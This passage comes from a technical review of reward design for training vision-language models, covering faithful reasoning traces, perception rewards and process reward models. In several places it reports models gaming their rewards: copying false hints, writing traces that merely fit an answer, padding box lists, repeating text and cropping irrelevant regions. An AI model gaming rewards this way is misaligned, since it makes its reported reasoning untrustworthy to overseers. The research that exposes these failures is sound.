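Kancheti and colleagues also tried putting the new scores directly into the reward. In the additive version, a third of the reward was for a correct answer, a third for a correct answer with a consistent trace, and a third for good boxes in the right format. In the multiplicative version, half was for a correct answer with a consistent trace, and half for the boxes and format.

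| Training of the 7B model | Accuracy | Inconsistent responses |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness and format only | 65.2% | 26.1% |
| Additive reward | 65.0% | 4.2% |
| Multiplicative reward | 63.5% | 19.6% |
| Consistency constraint only | 66.2% | 0.5% |
| All three constraints, fixed weights | 66.3% | 1.1% |
| Faithful GRPO | 67.2% | 1.7% |

Simple addition failed in a limited sense. It removed most of the inconsistency but brought no gain in accuracy. The team's explanation is that GRPO normalizes the sum of the terms, so a term that varies a lot within a group can drown out the others. If the answers differ by a full point and the box scores by 0.1, the boxes hardly affect the advantages. Faithful GRPO instead normalizes each score separately and then combines the results:

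$$A = A_{\text{task}} + \sum_k \lambda_k A_k.$$

With separate normalization, a difference of 0.1 in the box scores can count as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer, before the weights apply. Small errors by a judge can grow in the same way. A score that is the same for every rollout cancels out in a single sum, as Kancheti and colleagues also argue, but it cancels out under separate normalization too, so it cannot explain the improvement.

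The poor result of the multiplicative version is harder to explain. Zhao and colleagues also gave credit only to answers that were both correct and consistent with the reasoning trace, and in their experiments correct answers did stay consistent with the trace. The box term, which only Kancheti and colleagues used, may explain the difference.

Adjusting the weights during training raised accuracy by 0.8 points over fixed weights but left slightly more inconsistency, so separate normalization seems to have produced most of the improvement. More than half of the overall accuracy gain came from MindCube, where accuracy rose from 41.7% to 49.3%. Accuracy fell slightly on two of the seven benchmarks. For a 3B model, average accuracy rose from 61.3% to 62.4%.

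The share of visual sentences that were true rose from 72.7% to 86.0%. A Qwen model graded the traces during training, but GPT-5.4 produced the final figures, so the gains don't come just from fitting the model that graded the training traces.

### Consistent traces that are false or written to fit

A reward for consistency does not require the trace to be true. For example, the umbrella-chart trace would earn the reward even though it read both bars 10 too high. The Faithful GRPO model's traces were nearly always consistent with its answers across the seven benchmarks, but on MindCube, the hardest of them, only 60.1% of its visual sentences were true, up from 37.3% with ordinary GRPO.

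The model may also learn to write a trace that fits its answer instead of basing the answer on the trace. This may be easier to learn when answering directly from the image works better than reasoning, as it did for the original 7B model. In one response that Kancheti and colleagues present as a success, the model writes four times, in slightly different words, that there are three giraffes, and then answers three. The trace is consistent and true, but it contains little that could have helped the model count.

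Intervention tests could help separate these possibilities. Cutting or corrupting the traces after consistency training would show whether the answers had come to depend on them more. But the evidence for all three remedies comes from judges, benchmark accuracy and, for ACRE, shuffled options.

Some researchers have begun to train for that dependence. Yu and colleagues propose rewards for causal importance and for how easily a reader can verify the answer from the trace. *Why2Speak* (2026), on models that decide whether to intervene in a situation, uses

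$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{decision correct}]\,(1 + 0.3\,\text{dep}),$$

where dep indicates whether the model's decision changes when it completes its reasoning instead of stopping early. A correct decision therefore earns 1.3 if the rest of the reasoning changed it and 1 if it did not. This targets causal influence more directly than a consistency judge does, but it also favours a model that starts with the wrong decision and then corrects it over one that is right from the start.

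*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) changes the training updates instead of adding a reward. In experiments on arithmetic problems with hints, the researchers altered the hint in either the prompt or the trace and compared how much the answer shifted. With the modified updates, answers depended more on the trace and less directly on the prompt. *Be Faithful When Response* (2026) applies the idea to VLMs before reinforcement learning begins, by keeping only example traces that pass a judge's checks and have a positive causal score. Testing every step during training would be more thorough, but *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, describes this as generally impractical because it requires controlled changes to the traces that the model generates.

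Rewarding consistency can also create a shortcut. When Zhao and colleagues combined their consistency reward with the true and false hints, training became unstable and often collapsed, with the model copying the hints. They suggest that true hints made full reward too easy to earn. Copying a hint always produces a consistent response, and the copied answer is correct for half of the hinted questions. Suppose a model that checks the image instead is right 65% of the time, and 70% of those right answers have consistent traces. It would earn the reward on about 46% of the hinted questions, compared with 50% for copying. If the reward depended on correctness alone, checking the image would earn it more often than copying, on 65% of the questions compared with 50%.

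In one example, a false caption described the item between a bowl of hummus and some chocolates as celery sticks. The model trained with hints alone wrote its own description of the picture and correctly answered "carrot sticks". The model trained with hints and the consistency reward repeated the caption in its trace and answered "celery sticks", a response the consistency judge would accept.

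## Rewarding true statements about the image

A judge that sees only the text can tell whether an answer follows from a trace, but not whether the sticks in the picture are carrots or celery. Perception needs its own score because it can fail even when the reasoning is sound. If a model reads the umbrella chart's March bar correctly as 40 but reads the April bar, which is 60, as 70, it will subtract correctly and still answer 30 instead of 20. If it reads both bars 10 too high, the errors cancel, and it gets the right answer and the full reward.

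Researchers have tried scoring the trace by comparing it with known facts, testing whether its description of the image is enough to answer the question, showing the trace and the image to a judge, and checking the coordinates of the regions the model refers to. Each score requires labels or computation, and a model can raise any of them to some extent without perceiving the image any more accurately.

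### Whether answer rewards already improve perception

In *Perception-R1*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained two 7B models, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, on Geometry3K with the usual rewards for correctness and format, then read 75 wrong answers from each. Misreading the image caused 68% to 78% of the errors, depending on the model and the benchmark.

They also compared each model before and after training on the same 50 MathVista problems, using McNemar's test. The test counts only problems where one version read the image correctly and the other misread it. If training made no difference, each of these problems would be equally likely to favour either version, like a coin toss. Each model had six such problems. They split 5 to 1 for Qwen2-VL and 4 to 2 for Qwen2.5-VL, apparently in favour of the trained version both times. A fair coin gives splits at least that uneven with probabilities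 of 0.22 and 0.69, so neither result is significant.

This is weak evidence that answer rewards leave perception unchanged, because with six problems only a 6 to 0 split would have been significant. But it fits the results of *Same Reward, Different Skills*, where training on the same geometry questions taught a 3B model to report marked values but barely improved its ability to locate a named point.

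### Comparing the trace with reference facts

Xiao and colleagues' remedy is to reward the model for stating facts that the solution needs. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro attempt the 2,101 training problems in Geometry3K and kept the 1,442 it solved correctly. A text model then extracted the visual facts, such as "GE = 10", from each solution. In a manual check, 96% of these facts were accurate.

During training, a text-only judge reads each response and decides whether it reflects each fact. The perception reward is the share it finds:

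$$r_v = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} o_j,$$

where $m$ is the number of facts and $o_j$ is 1 if the response reflects fact $j$ and 0 otherwise. A trace that gets three of four facts right scores 0.75, whatever its final answer. The total reward adds this score to the usual terms for correctness and format. It also includes a penalty for repetition, because the perception reward had made the model repeat itself.

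On the same 50 problems, the split between the original Qwen2.5-VL and the new model was 10 to 2, which is significant (p = 0.04), but this doesn't compare the new model with the one trained on answers alone. Average accuracy over eight benchmarks was 50.6% with ordinary GRPO, 51.7% with the repetition penalty but no perception reward, and 53.0% with the full method, so rewarding perception added about 1.4 points.

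A later comparison was less favourable. Cho, Park and Park (2026), in *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?*, retrained the method and several others on Geometry3K. The method averaged 34.8% at 3B and 41.3% at 7B, slightly below ordinary GRPO at 35.2% and 42.0%. Part of the difference may be due to training data, since GRPO was trained on all 2,101 problems and the method on only the 1,442 that had reference facts.

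The method needs one solution from a strong model for each training problem and a judge call for every rollout. The formula gives credit for true facts but subtracts nothing for false ones, so a model could earn credit by stating several possible lengths for a segment if one of them is right. The judge can also give credit too easily. When Xiao and colleagues used a 7B text model as the judge, the perception reward rose quickly and levelled off early, but the model's MathVerse score fell from 47.4% before training to 46.1% after it.

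### Answering again from the description alone

Reference facts are unnecessary if the question itself can test the description. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition*, introduced a method called Vision-SR1, in which the model answers every training question twice. It first looks at the image and writes a description, a trace and an answer. Then it receives only the question and its own description, and answers again. The reward is

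$$r = r_{\text{ans}} + r_{\text{visual}} + \alpha\, r_{\text{format}},$$

where $r_{\text{ans}}$ is 1 if the first answer is right and $r_{\text{visual}}$ is 1 if the second one is.

The second term measures sufficiency, which is whether the description contains enough information to answer the question. The table gives an example in which the question is how many more umbrellas the shop sold in April than in March.

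| Description | Likely second answer | $r_{\text{visual}}$ | Is the description true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March is 40 and April is 60. | 20 | 1 | Yes |
| The chart shows umbrella sales by month. | A guess | Usually 0 | Yes |
| March is 40 and April is 70. | 30 | 0 | No |
| March is 50 and April is 70. | 20 | 1 | No |
| April is 20 higher than March. | 20 | 1 | Yes |

The reward correctly rejects the vague description and the one that misreads a single bar, but accepts the one that misreads both bars by the same amount. The last description includes the answer. It happens to be true, but a model could have written it after guessing 20 without reading either bar. If the model always does this, the second answer repeats the first, and $r_{\text{visual}}$ adds no information about perception.

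Other teams have tried to keep the answer out of the description. *Seeing with You* (2026) describes using a language model to read the question and the description and set the reward to zero if it finds the answer in the description. In *Visionary-R1* (2025), the prompt for the second answer includes an instruction to filter out any reasoning or answers in the description. Neither fix can work well for simple questions. If the question is what colour a car is, "the car is red" is both the evidence and the answer, so a strict checker would reject the only useful description.

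If the model can answer a question from the question's text alone, even an empty description passes. The method therefore works best with training questions that require the image.

Vision-SR1 needs no labels beyond the reference answers and no outside judge during training, but it adds a second, text-only answer to every rollout. Removing $r_{\text{visual}}$ while keeping the output format lowered average accuracy over eight benchmarks from 52.9% to 51.5% for the 3B model and from 58.8% to 57.7% for the 7B model.

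Li and colleagues also measured how often a model answered correctly even though its description of the image was insufficient. They tested sufficiency by having Gemini 2.5 Flash try to answer from the description. For the 7B model, the new reward lowered this rate from 7.9% to 6.7% on average. The whole improvement came from MathVerse, where the rate fell from 15.5% to 4.7%. The rate rose on four of the other seven benchmarks. For the 3B model, they report a fall from 7.6% to 5.6%, but their figures for the individual benchmarks average about 5.7% without the reward and 5.8% with it. The evidence that the reward reduces shortcuts is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it raises accuracy.

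### Showing the description to a judge

A judge that sees the image can reject the description in which both bars are 10 too high. *More Than the Final Answer* (Just, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o as such a judge to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its method, PeRL-VL, makes the model describe the image before writing its reasoning trace. GPT-4o gives the description a 1 if it is true to the image and sufficient to solve the problem, and a 0 otherwise.

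They compared two ways of using this score. One adds it to the reward, with a weight of 0.45 for the description, 0.45 for the answer and 0.1 for format. The other is a gate, which gives credit for a correct answer only if the description also passes:

$$r = 0.1\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.9\,r_{\text{ans}}\,r_{\text{desc}}.$$

A well-formatted response with a correct answer and a false description earns 0.55 under the sum but 0.1 under the gate. If the description were not scored, the response would earn 1.0.

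The headline result is a rise in average accuracy from 63.3% to 68.8% over five benchmarks, although the results table gives the starting average as 62.6%. The rise includes the effect of an earlier stage in which the model imitated text-only solutions to 20,000 mathematics and coding problems. The effect of the description reward is easier to judge from the runs without that stage, where training on answers alone gave 64.3%, the sum gave 66.6% and the gate gave 67.2%.

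Two-thirds of the gate's advantage over answer-only training came from HallusionBench, which tests whether models ignore or misread the image and is the benchmark most closely related to true description. The original model scored 43.8% on it. Answer-only training lowered the score to 37.7%, while the gate raised it to 47.2%.

Just and colleagues also had GPT-4o check traces from the training runs against the images. With answer-only training, 41.4% of responses with right answers contained wrong solutions. The gate reduced this to 33.2% and the sum to 33.4%, so most of the benefit came from scoring the description at all.

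GPT-4o both supplied the reward and did this check, so part of the improvement may come from the model learning what GPT-4o accepts. The answer-only model also wrote no separate description, and writing one may have helped even without the reward. But the benchmark scores do not depend on GPT-4o, and they support the idea that training with this reward taught the model something useful.

The judge is the main expense. If each of the 100 training steps covered 512 questions with 16 responses each, as the settings suggest, GPT-4o had to grade about 820,000 descriptions. When the team used the original 7B model as the judge instead, the average was 65.2%, a gain less than a third as large as with GPT-4o. With either judge, a model can also earn the reward by saying little that could be marked wrong, or by making the same mistakes as the judge. A model that has written a perfect description can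 still fail to use it in the trace.

### Points and boxes

Coordinates are easier to check than sentences because a program can compare them with a reference. ViGoRL and TreeVGR both write coordinates into their reasoning traces, though their answers did not always follow from those traces. Their rewards treat the coordinates differently.

ViGoRL first learns by imitation to attach a point in the image to each step of its reasoning. Reinforcement learning then rewards a correct final answer and the required format. This needs no labelled points, but the reward does not check whether the point for a step about a dog is on the dog. A model can satisfy the format with points anywhere in the image, and the reward discourages this only if misplaced points make a correct answer less likely.

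TreeVGR's training adds a reward for the overlap, measured by IoU, between the boxes in the trace and reference boxes. This requires every training image to have boxes drawn around the relevant objects. The reward is the mean of two scores. The first averages the best overlap for each reference box, which penalizes missing objects, and the second averages the best overlap for each predicted box, which penalizes extra boxes. If there is one reference box and the model lists five boxes, one with an IoU of 0.8 and four with no overlap, the first score is 0.8 and the second is 0.8/5 = 0.16, so the reward is 0.48. With the first score alone, adding boxes would never lower the reward.

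*VLM-R1* (2025) trained a model to find objects from a list of categories, some of which were absent from the image. The reward was a standard detection score that was too lenient about extra boxes, so the model learned to report too many categories and boxes, including duplicates, while still scoring fairly high. The team fixed this with a reward that discourages overly long lists of predictions. Faithful GRPO's box score has a similar effect.

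A perfect box shows only that the model has found the right place. A model can draw a box exactly around the April bar and still misread its value as 70.

### Models that crop and zoom

Some VLMs can zoom in on part of an image while they reason. The model writes the coordinates of a region, a program crops and enlarges it, and the model continues with the new image tokens added to the sequence. This helps with small details that the original image tokens represent poorly. In principle, it also makes the model's perception easier to inspect, because a reader can check whether the crop shows what the question is about.

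DeepEyes, a 7B model from 2025, learned to use a crop tool through reinforcement learning, without example traces. Its reward includes a bonus for using the tool, but only when the final answer is correct, so cropping alone doesn't earn it. The bonus requires no labelled regions, but a model that can answer correctly without cropping can crop any part of the image and still earn it.

The paper on CodeV, a later model that edits images by writing code, tested for this problem by checking whether the crops contained the evidence the question asked about. It found that recent models often answered visual search questions correctly after cropping irrelevant regions or ignoring the tool's output, so high accuracy did not show that the crops had helped. CodeV's training scores each image operation from the question and the operation's output, rather than from the trace's description of it.

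Such a score needs either a judge call for each crop or reference boxes to compare the crop with. A model could also exploit it by cropping nearly the whole image, since that crop will almost always contain the evidence. Limiting the crop size would help. To find out whether the model used the crop, researchers could replace it with a blank image and see whether the answer changes, much as they cut or corrupt traces to test causal faithfulness.

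Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?*, also object that training with repeated tool calls takes a lot of computation and engineering, and that the gains in perception are often small and come with worse reasoning. They prefer to have the model write down what it sees.

### Directing the reward to the part that failed

Even with a good perception score, a later mistake can give correct readings of the image a negative weight if the algorithm adds that score to the other rewards and spreads the total evenly over the response.

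Wang and colleagues' method, MoCA, separates the two kinds of text. The model writes its observations and its reasoning in separate marked blocks, and a text-only model then tries to answer the question from the observations alone. If it succeeds although the VLM's own answer was wrong, the fault probably lies in the reasoning, so the algorithm changes the advantage $A$ of the observation tokens to

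$$A + \alpha|A|.$$

With $\alpha$ = 0.5, a penalty of −0.8 would shrink to −0.4. As in Vision-SR1, a description can pass the test just by including the answer, and a text model can also fail on a good description. Wang and colleagues expect such failures to be rare. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) instead uses a trained scorer to lower the advantage of the tokens that describe something false.

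Even when the two kinds of token are separated in the text, an update for either kind can change the same weights. Cho and colleagues' method, MSPO, therefore uses a perception score to train the vision encoder and the usual reward for correct answers to train the projector and the language model.

The perception score comes from checklists. For 1,949 of the Geometry3K problems, GPT-5.6 Luna wrote short questions about details that are visible in the diagram and necessary for the solution, such as the length marked on a segment. There are 6,628 of them, or about 3.4 per problem. The model answers each one 12 times, separately from the main problem, and the program groups the answers into 12 trials of the full checklist. With $\phi$ as the model's true but unknown chance of answering a checklist question correctly, the reward for a trial is

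$$S = \pm\,\big|2\Pr(\phi > 0.7) - 1\big|,$$

with a plus sign if more than 70% of the answers in that trial are right and a minus sign otherwise. The probability starts from the assumption that every value of $\phi$ is equally likely, and then takes the answers into account. On a checklist of four questions, four right answers earn +0.66, three earn +0.06 and two earn −0.67. Three out of four is just above the threshold and so gives hardly any evidence either way.

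The algorithm compares the trials with one another, as GRPO does, and sets an advantage to zero if its sign disagrees with the sign of the reward. It also gives more weight to problems the model solves about half the time. The table shows average accuracy over seven benchmarks for the 3B model, which scored 33.6% before training.

| What trains the vision encoder | What trains the projector and language model | Accuracy |
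|---|---|---|
| Answers | Answers | 35.2% |
| Nothing (frozen) | Answers | 35.9% |
| Answers and checklists | Answers | 36.1% |
| Answers and checklists | Answers and checklists | 34.0% |
| Checklists | Answers | 37.2% |

Freezing the encoder worked slightly better than training it with the answer reward. Using the checklists to train the whole model removed most of the benefit of training, so which part of the model the perception reward trains may matter as much as how accurate the reward is. The 7B model scored 44.0% with MSPO and 42.0% with ordinary GRPO.

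The size of the gain depends on the settings. Cho and colleagues tried 35 combinations of the threshold and the weight on the encoder's update for the 3B model. All of them beat ordinary GRPO, but 11 did no better than freezing the encoder. Each run lasted only 16 steps. It is too early to say that every encoder needs its own reward, especially since *Same Reward, Different Skills* reports large gains with a frozen encoder in finding points on plots.

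Cho and colleagues also sorted responses to the Geometry3K validation problems by whether the perception and the answer were each right or wrong. MSPO produced more responses with both right than GRPO did, and fewer with both wrong. Responses with only one of the two right were also less common overall. On the validation checklists, the MSPO model gave 7,084 right answers out of 11,316, or 62.6%. That was 175 more than the model trained with PAPO, or only 1.5 percentage points.

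MSPO needs a checklist for each new dataset, and each training step took about 26 minutes longer than with GRPO on the team's hardware. The quality of the questions also matters. Accuracy dropped to 36.0% with an earlier checklist prompt that allowed questions that were about facts stated in the problem or required a step of inference. The language model cannot learn to exploit the checklists directly, since they train only the encoder. But it answers the checklist questions separately from the problem, so it could get every one right and still misdescribe the diagram in its solution.

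Suspicious words can also be identified from the model's own probabilities, which requires fewer resources. *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that only a small minority of the tokens in a trace depend strongly on the image. But dependence alone does not show that the model has read the image correctly, so *Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation* (Zhang and Liao, 2026) combined it with the model's uncertainty about the next token. In 12,800 traces from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, uncertainty fell as dependence on the image rose when the final answer was right. It stayed high in the other traces, possibly because the model processed the image without extracting the information it needed.

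Their method, TPAE, measures both quantities for every token, using a masked copy of the image as PAPO does. For each distinct token, it calculates the typical combination in the correct rollouts for the same question. It then measures how far each occurrence lies from that typical combination, as a distance $M$ in standard deviations, and penalizes only the outliers:

$$A' = A + \text{sigmoid}\big(\min(0,\ 3.03 - M)\big) - 0.5.$$

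Tokens within 3.03 standard deviations keep their advantage. At 5 standard deviations, the penalty is 0.38, so an advantage of +1.22 becomes +0.84 and one of −0.82 becomes −1.20. The penalty never exceeds 0.5. TPAE can therefore penalize a token for depending unusually strongly on the image, rather than simply giving more weight to tokens that depend on it.

Three annotators examined 200 outliers from failed traces and attributed 68.5% to misreading the image and 18.8% to faulty reasoning. Adding TPAE to GRPO raised average accuracy across seven benchmarks from 43.9% to 47.6% for the 7B model, and from 58.3% to 60.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

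TPAE needs only extra passes through the model with the masked image, with no labels or judge. But it checks whether a token looks typical, not whether it is true. A confident misreading can look typical, and the correct rollouts used as the standard may also contain misreadings. A token that appears in none of the correct rollouts gets no penalty, so if only the failed traces mention a nonexistent red cup, the word "red" may go unpenalized. Zhang and Liao report their gains as benchmark accuracy, which does not show how much of the improvement came from more accurate perception.

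## Models trained to score each step

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a reasoning trace, usually by estimating the probability that the step is correct. A prompted judge can do this too, but a PRM learns the task from labelled examples. Researchers have mostly used PRMs for best-of-N selection, in which a model samples N responses and the PRM picks one, without further training the model. The scores can also serve as rewards.

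Labeling the steps is the hard part of training these models. People can mark the mistakes in a few thousand solutions, but hardly in a few hundred thousand. The usual cheap substitute is to score each step by the final answers it leads to, which brings back many of the problems of the outcome reward.

### Origins in text mathematics

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a 70B text model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Training on answers alone left 23.5% of final answers wrong, and imitating human solutions left 22.3% wrong. The reasoning differed more. Among solutions with right answers, people found at least one wrong step in 19.8% after training on answers and in 11.4% after imitation. These rates are rough, since the 19.8% would be 7.9% if both raters had to object to a step and 31.7% if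 one objection was enough.

To train a PRM, the team asked annotators to find the first major mistake in each solution, a step that is false or that one would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before it were labelled correct and the rest incorrect. This produced 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions. When the PRM helped choose among 96 sampled solutions, 14.1% of the chosen answers were wrong, and 3.5% of the solutions with right answers contained a wrong step.

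A scorer trained only on whether the final answer was right did almost as well, at 14.8% and 4.4%. Its scores agreed better with the human step labels than with the answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues warned that this might be specific to the dataset. Its answers are whole numbers and its problems have no images to misread, as in Wen and colleagues' competition problems, so the result may not carry over to multiple-choice questions about images.

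In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label the steps in solutions to harder competition problems, creating the PRM800K dataset. On these problems, scoring each step clearly beat scoring only the outcome. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes such labelling as high-quality but slow, costly and hard to scale, especially when it requires expert annotators.

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the annotators with a model that tries to finish the solution from each step. The resulting PRM was used to choose among 256 solutions from a 70B Llama 2 model to each of 500 competition problems. Its choice was right on 44.5% of them, compared with 40.4% for an outcome scorer and 39.4% for majority vote, which takes the most common answer. With solutions from a 67B DeepSeek model, the PRM led both alternatives by less than two points.

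Later results in text were mixed. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites Zheng and colleagues' finding that existing PRMs typically failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and the competition set MATH, and that prompted language models found errors more reliably.

### Splitting, training and combining

To build a PRM, developers split traces into steps, label the steps, train a model to predict the labels, and choose a rule that turns the step scores into one score for the whole response.

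Traces often come with line breaks or numbered steps. *VisualPRM* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduces an 8B scorer for questions about images and limits traces to 12 steps, merging neighbouring steps in longer ones. Its training traces average 5.6 steps of about 23 words each. How a trace is split matters because each step gets only one label. If a step contains both a misread bar and a correct subtraction, the label cannot show which part is wrong.

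Training usually treats the task as classification. With $y_i = 1$ for a correct step, $y_i = 0$ for an incorrect one, and $r_i$ for the predicted probability that step $i$ is correct, the loss for a trace of $K$ steps is

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\big].$$

A score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss if the step is correct and 2.30 if it is not, so confident mistakes add the most. VisualPRM uses the probability of a plus sign after each step as that step's score, which lets it score the whole trace in one pass. Some PRMs write an explanation before scoring, which also identifies the error but requires generating more text. *PRO-Step* (2026) credits GenPRM, a text model from 2025, with introducing this approach.

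The rule for combining the scores can decide which response wins. The table compares two responses of four steps each.

| Rule | Steps scored 0.95, 0.90, 0.30, 0.90 | All steps scored 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Product | 0.23 | 0.24 |

*Math-Shepherd* uses the minimum step score, on the reasoning that one wrong step can spoil a solution. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) uses the product of the scores, which penalizes length, since five steps at 0.95 give 0.77 and twelve give 0.54. For VisualPRM, the average worked best. When it chose among eight responses from the 8B model InternVL2.5, accuracy over seven benchmarks was 41.1% with the average, 40.4% with the minimum and 35.9% with the maximum. The minimum depends on a single noisy score, while averaging lets some errors cancel.

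### Labels from continuations

*Math-Shepherd* defines a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer. To label step $i$, a model receives the question and the trace up to that step, then writes several continuations. The estimate, known as a Monte Carlo estimate because it relies on random sampling, is

$$mc_i = \frac{\text{continuations that end in the right answer}}{\text{all continuations from step } i}.$$

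A soft label is this fraction, while a hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. Math-Shepherd sampled 8 continuations for each step, and VisualPRM sampled 16, giving the model the image each time. Both trained their scorers on hard labels. The VisualPRM dataset needed no human labelling and contains about 400,000 solutions and 2 million steps, which implies roughly 32 million continuations.

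The method measures whether a step leads to right answers, and a false step can do that. Suppose the umbrella question offers the options 5, 10, 20 and 40, and a step misreads April's sales as 70 instead of 60. The difference from March is now 30, which is not an option, so the model guesses. The chance that at least one of eight guesses is right is

$$1 - 0.75^8 \approx 0.90,$$

and the hard label will then mark the misreading as correct. With 16 continuations the chance is 0.99. Extra samples make the estimate $mc_i$ more precise, but they make this label more likely to be wrong.

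A soft label would average 0.25 in this case, which is appropriately low, but it does not help if a step reads both bars 10 too high. Continuations that subtract correctly still reach the right answer, 20, so the false step scores 1 if they all do so, even on a question without options. The model can also look at the image again during a continuation and correct the misreading, and the correct answer then counts as evidence that the step was right.

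The opposite error occurs on hard questions, where a correct step can be labeled "incorrect" because all eight continuations from it fail. If each continuation has only a 5% chance of reaching the right answer, this happens 66% of the time.

When Wang, Gao and colleagues raised the share of continuations that must succeed to 12.5% and 25%, accuracy with eight responses fell from 41.1% to 40.5% and 40.0%. The second kind of error may explain this, because a threshold cannot distinguish a false step from a correct step on a difficult question. If a step counts as correct only when more than a quarter of 16 continuations succeed, a misreading followed by guesses passes 37% of the time, down from 99% when any success is enough. But a correct step on a question that the model solves 10% of the time passes only 2% of the time, down from 81%.

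They also tried labelling each step by whether it raised the success rate above the previous step's. Best-of-8 accuracy with these labels was only 37.4%, even though they seem closer to measuring what a step contributes. An estimate from 16 continuations has a standard error of 12.5 points when the true success rate is 50%, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 18 points, so most small changes are noise.

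An example from the dataset shows how fragile the labels can be. The question asks for the date in a scanned letter. The first step is only a statement that some steps will follow, and 1 of its 16 continuations succeeded. If that one had also failed, the step would have been labeled incorrect, even though it contains no claim about the letter.

The procedure labelled about 10% of the steps as incorrect, while people marked 29% of the steps in the same team's test set as incorrect. The test set had different questions, answered by different models, so the gap does not measure the labelling error, but it would be expected if the any-success rule is too lenient.

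### URSA's search and inserted errors

*Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) combined continuation labels with deliberate misreadings. The project, URSA, includes an 8B model that solves maths problems with images, and a scorer trained from that model.

The first source of labels is a binary search for the error in each of about 553,000 wrong solutions. A program samples continuations from the middle step. If any reaches the right answer, the program looks for the error in the second half, and otherwise in the first half. It repeats this on the remaining steps, so a trace of 12 steps needs about four checks instead of 12. The team added about 180,000 solutions with right answers and labelled all their steps as correct, including any that were false.

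The search saves computation but can locate an error at the wrong step. Suppose the misreading is in step 3 and the program checks step 6. If one continuation reaches the right option by chance, the program searches steps 7 to 12 and misses the misreading.

The second source uses deliberately inserted errors, so its labels do not depend on whether continuations reach the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Flash describes the image, takes a correct solution, and replaces a fact with one that is easy to confuse with it, such as a neighbouring length in a diagram. It then continues the reasoning from the altered fact and labels that step and everything after it as incorrect. A scorer trained on the resulting 302,000 or so examples has to penalize a misreading even when the later algebra is fluent. Because a language model chose the errors, they may differ from those a VLM makes when it looks at a picture.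 The method also labels valid deductions after the altered fact as incorrect.

Both sources helped. The table gives accuracy when the scorer chose among 32 responses from URSA's own 8B model.

| Training data for the scorer | MathVerse | MathVista (geometry) | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sources | 55.0% | 87.2% | 35.1% |
| Without inserted misreadings | 53.9% | 83.2% | 34.5% |
| Without the search | 53.0% | 83.0% | 34.2% |

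Removing the search data hurt performance slightly more, but there was more than twice as much of it. The inserted errors therefore contributed more per example, especially in geometry.

### Choosing among sampled responses

URSA's scorer beat majority vote, which reached 50.7%, 85.4% and 33.1% on the same three benchmarks. It also beat InternVL2.5-8B used as an outcome scorer, but that model had no training for the task, so the comparison does not show that scoring steps is better than scoring whole responses.

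Wang, Gao and colleagues ran a fairer test. They trained an outcome scorer on nearly the same data as VisualPRM, but treated each solution as one step with one label. The table shows InternVL2.5-8B's average accuracy over seven benchmarks, which was 32.8% with a single response.

| Responses sampled | Majority vote | Trained outcome scorer | VisualPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 38.8% | 39.7% | 41.2% |
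| 32 | 41.0% | 40.0% | 42.7% |
| 128 | 40.9% | 39.7% | 44.0% |

With eight responses, most of the improvement comes from sampling more responses, since majority vote achieves 6.0 of the 8.4 points without any scorer. The PRM's lead over the outcome scorer grows with the number of samples and is 4.3 points with 128 responses. This is probably because a larger set contains more wrong responses that look good overall, and the outcome scorer selects them more often.

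VisualPRM also improved models larger than itself and models from other developers. Using it to choose among eight responses raised InternVL2.5-78B from 46.0% to 51.9% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 41.4% to 45.1%. It also raised the text model Qwen2.5-7B from 75.5% to 81.6% on MATH-500, which has no images. Much of what VisualPRM learned must therefore be about mathematics and what good solutions generally look like, and we cannot tell from the benchmark gains alone how well it checks perception.

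The same study found that VLMs not trained to score steps were poor scorers. When InternVL2.5-8B chose among eight of its own responses, its accuracy was 33.2%, compared with 33.0% for a random choice. The 78B version reached 34.2%. Both models rated nearly every step positively and gave most solutions similar scores.

### Where step scoring helps

In *VILBENCH*, Tu, Feng and colleagues (2025) had seven VLMs score GPT-4o's responses without training them to do so. On four of five benchmarks, scoring the whole response worked better than scoring each step, by 0.3 points on average. On the fifth, RealWorldQA, which asks about everyday photographs, scoring each step worked better by 1.7 points.

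More worryingly, step scoring did not help on questions that depend heavily on the image. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 58.9% to 62.0% on the text-heavy part of MathVerse, but accuracy fell from 51.0% to 48.9% on the image-heavy part, where outcome scoring did almost the same. The baseline was GPT-4o's single most likely response, while the scorers chose among samples drawn with more randomness, which may account for some of the drop.

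Averaging the last two step scores worked better than using every step's score or only the last one, but it beat outcome scoring by only about half a point. Tu and colleagues think unclear step boundaries and irrelevant early steps make using every step's score less useful.

ViLBench consists of 600 questions on which step scoring had outperformed outcome scoring for six open models. This selection makes the benchmark useful for comparing step scorers, but it cannot show whether step scoring is better in general because the questions already favour it. The benchmark measures how often a scorer selects a correct answer, not whether the scorer identifies the incorrect steps.

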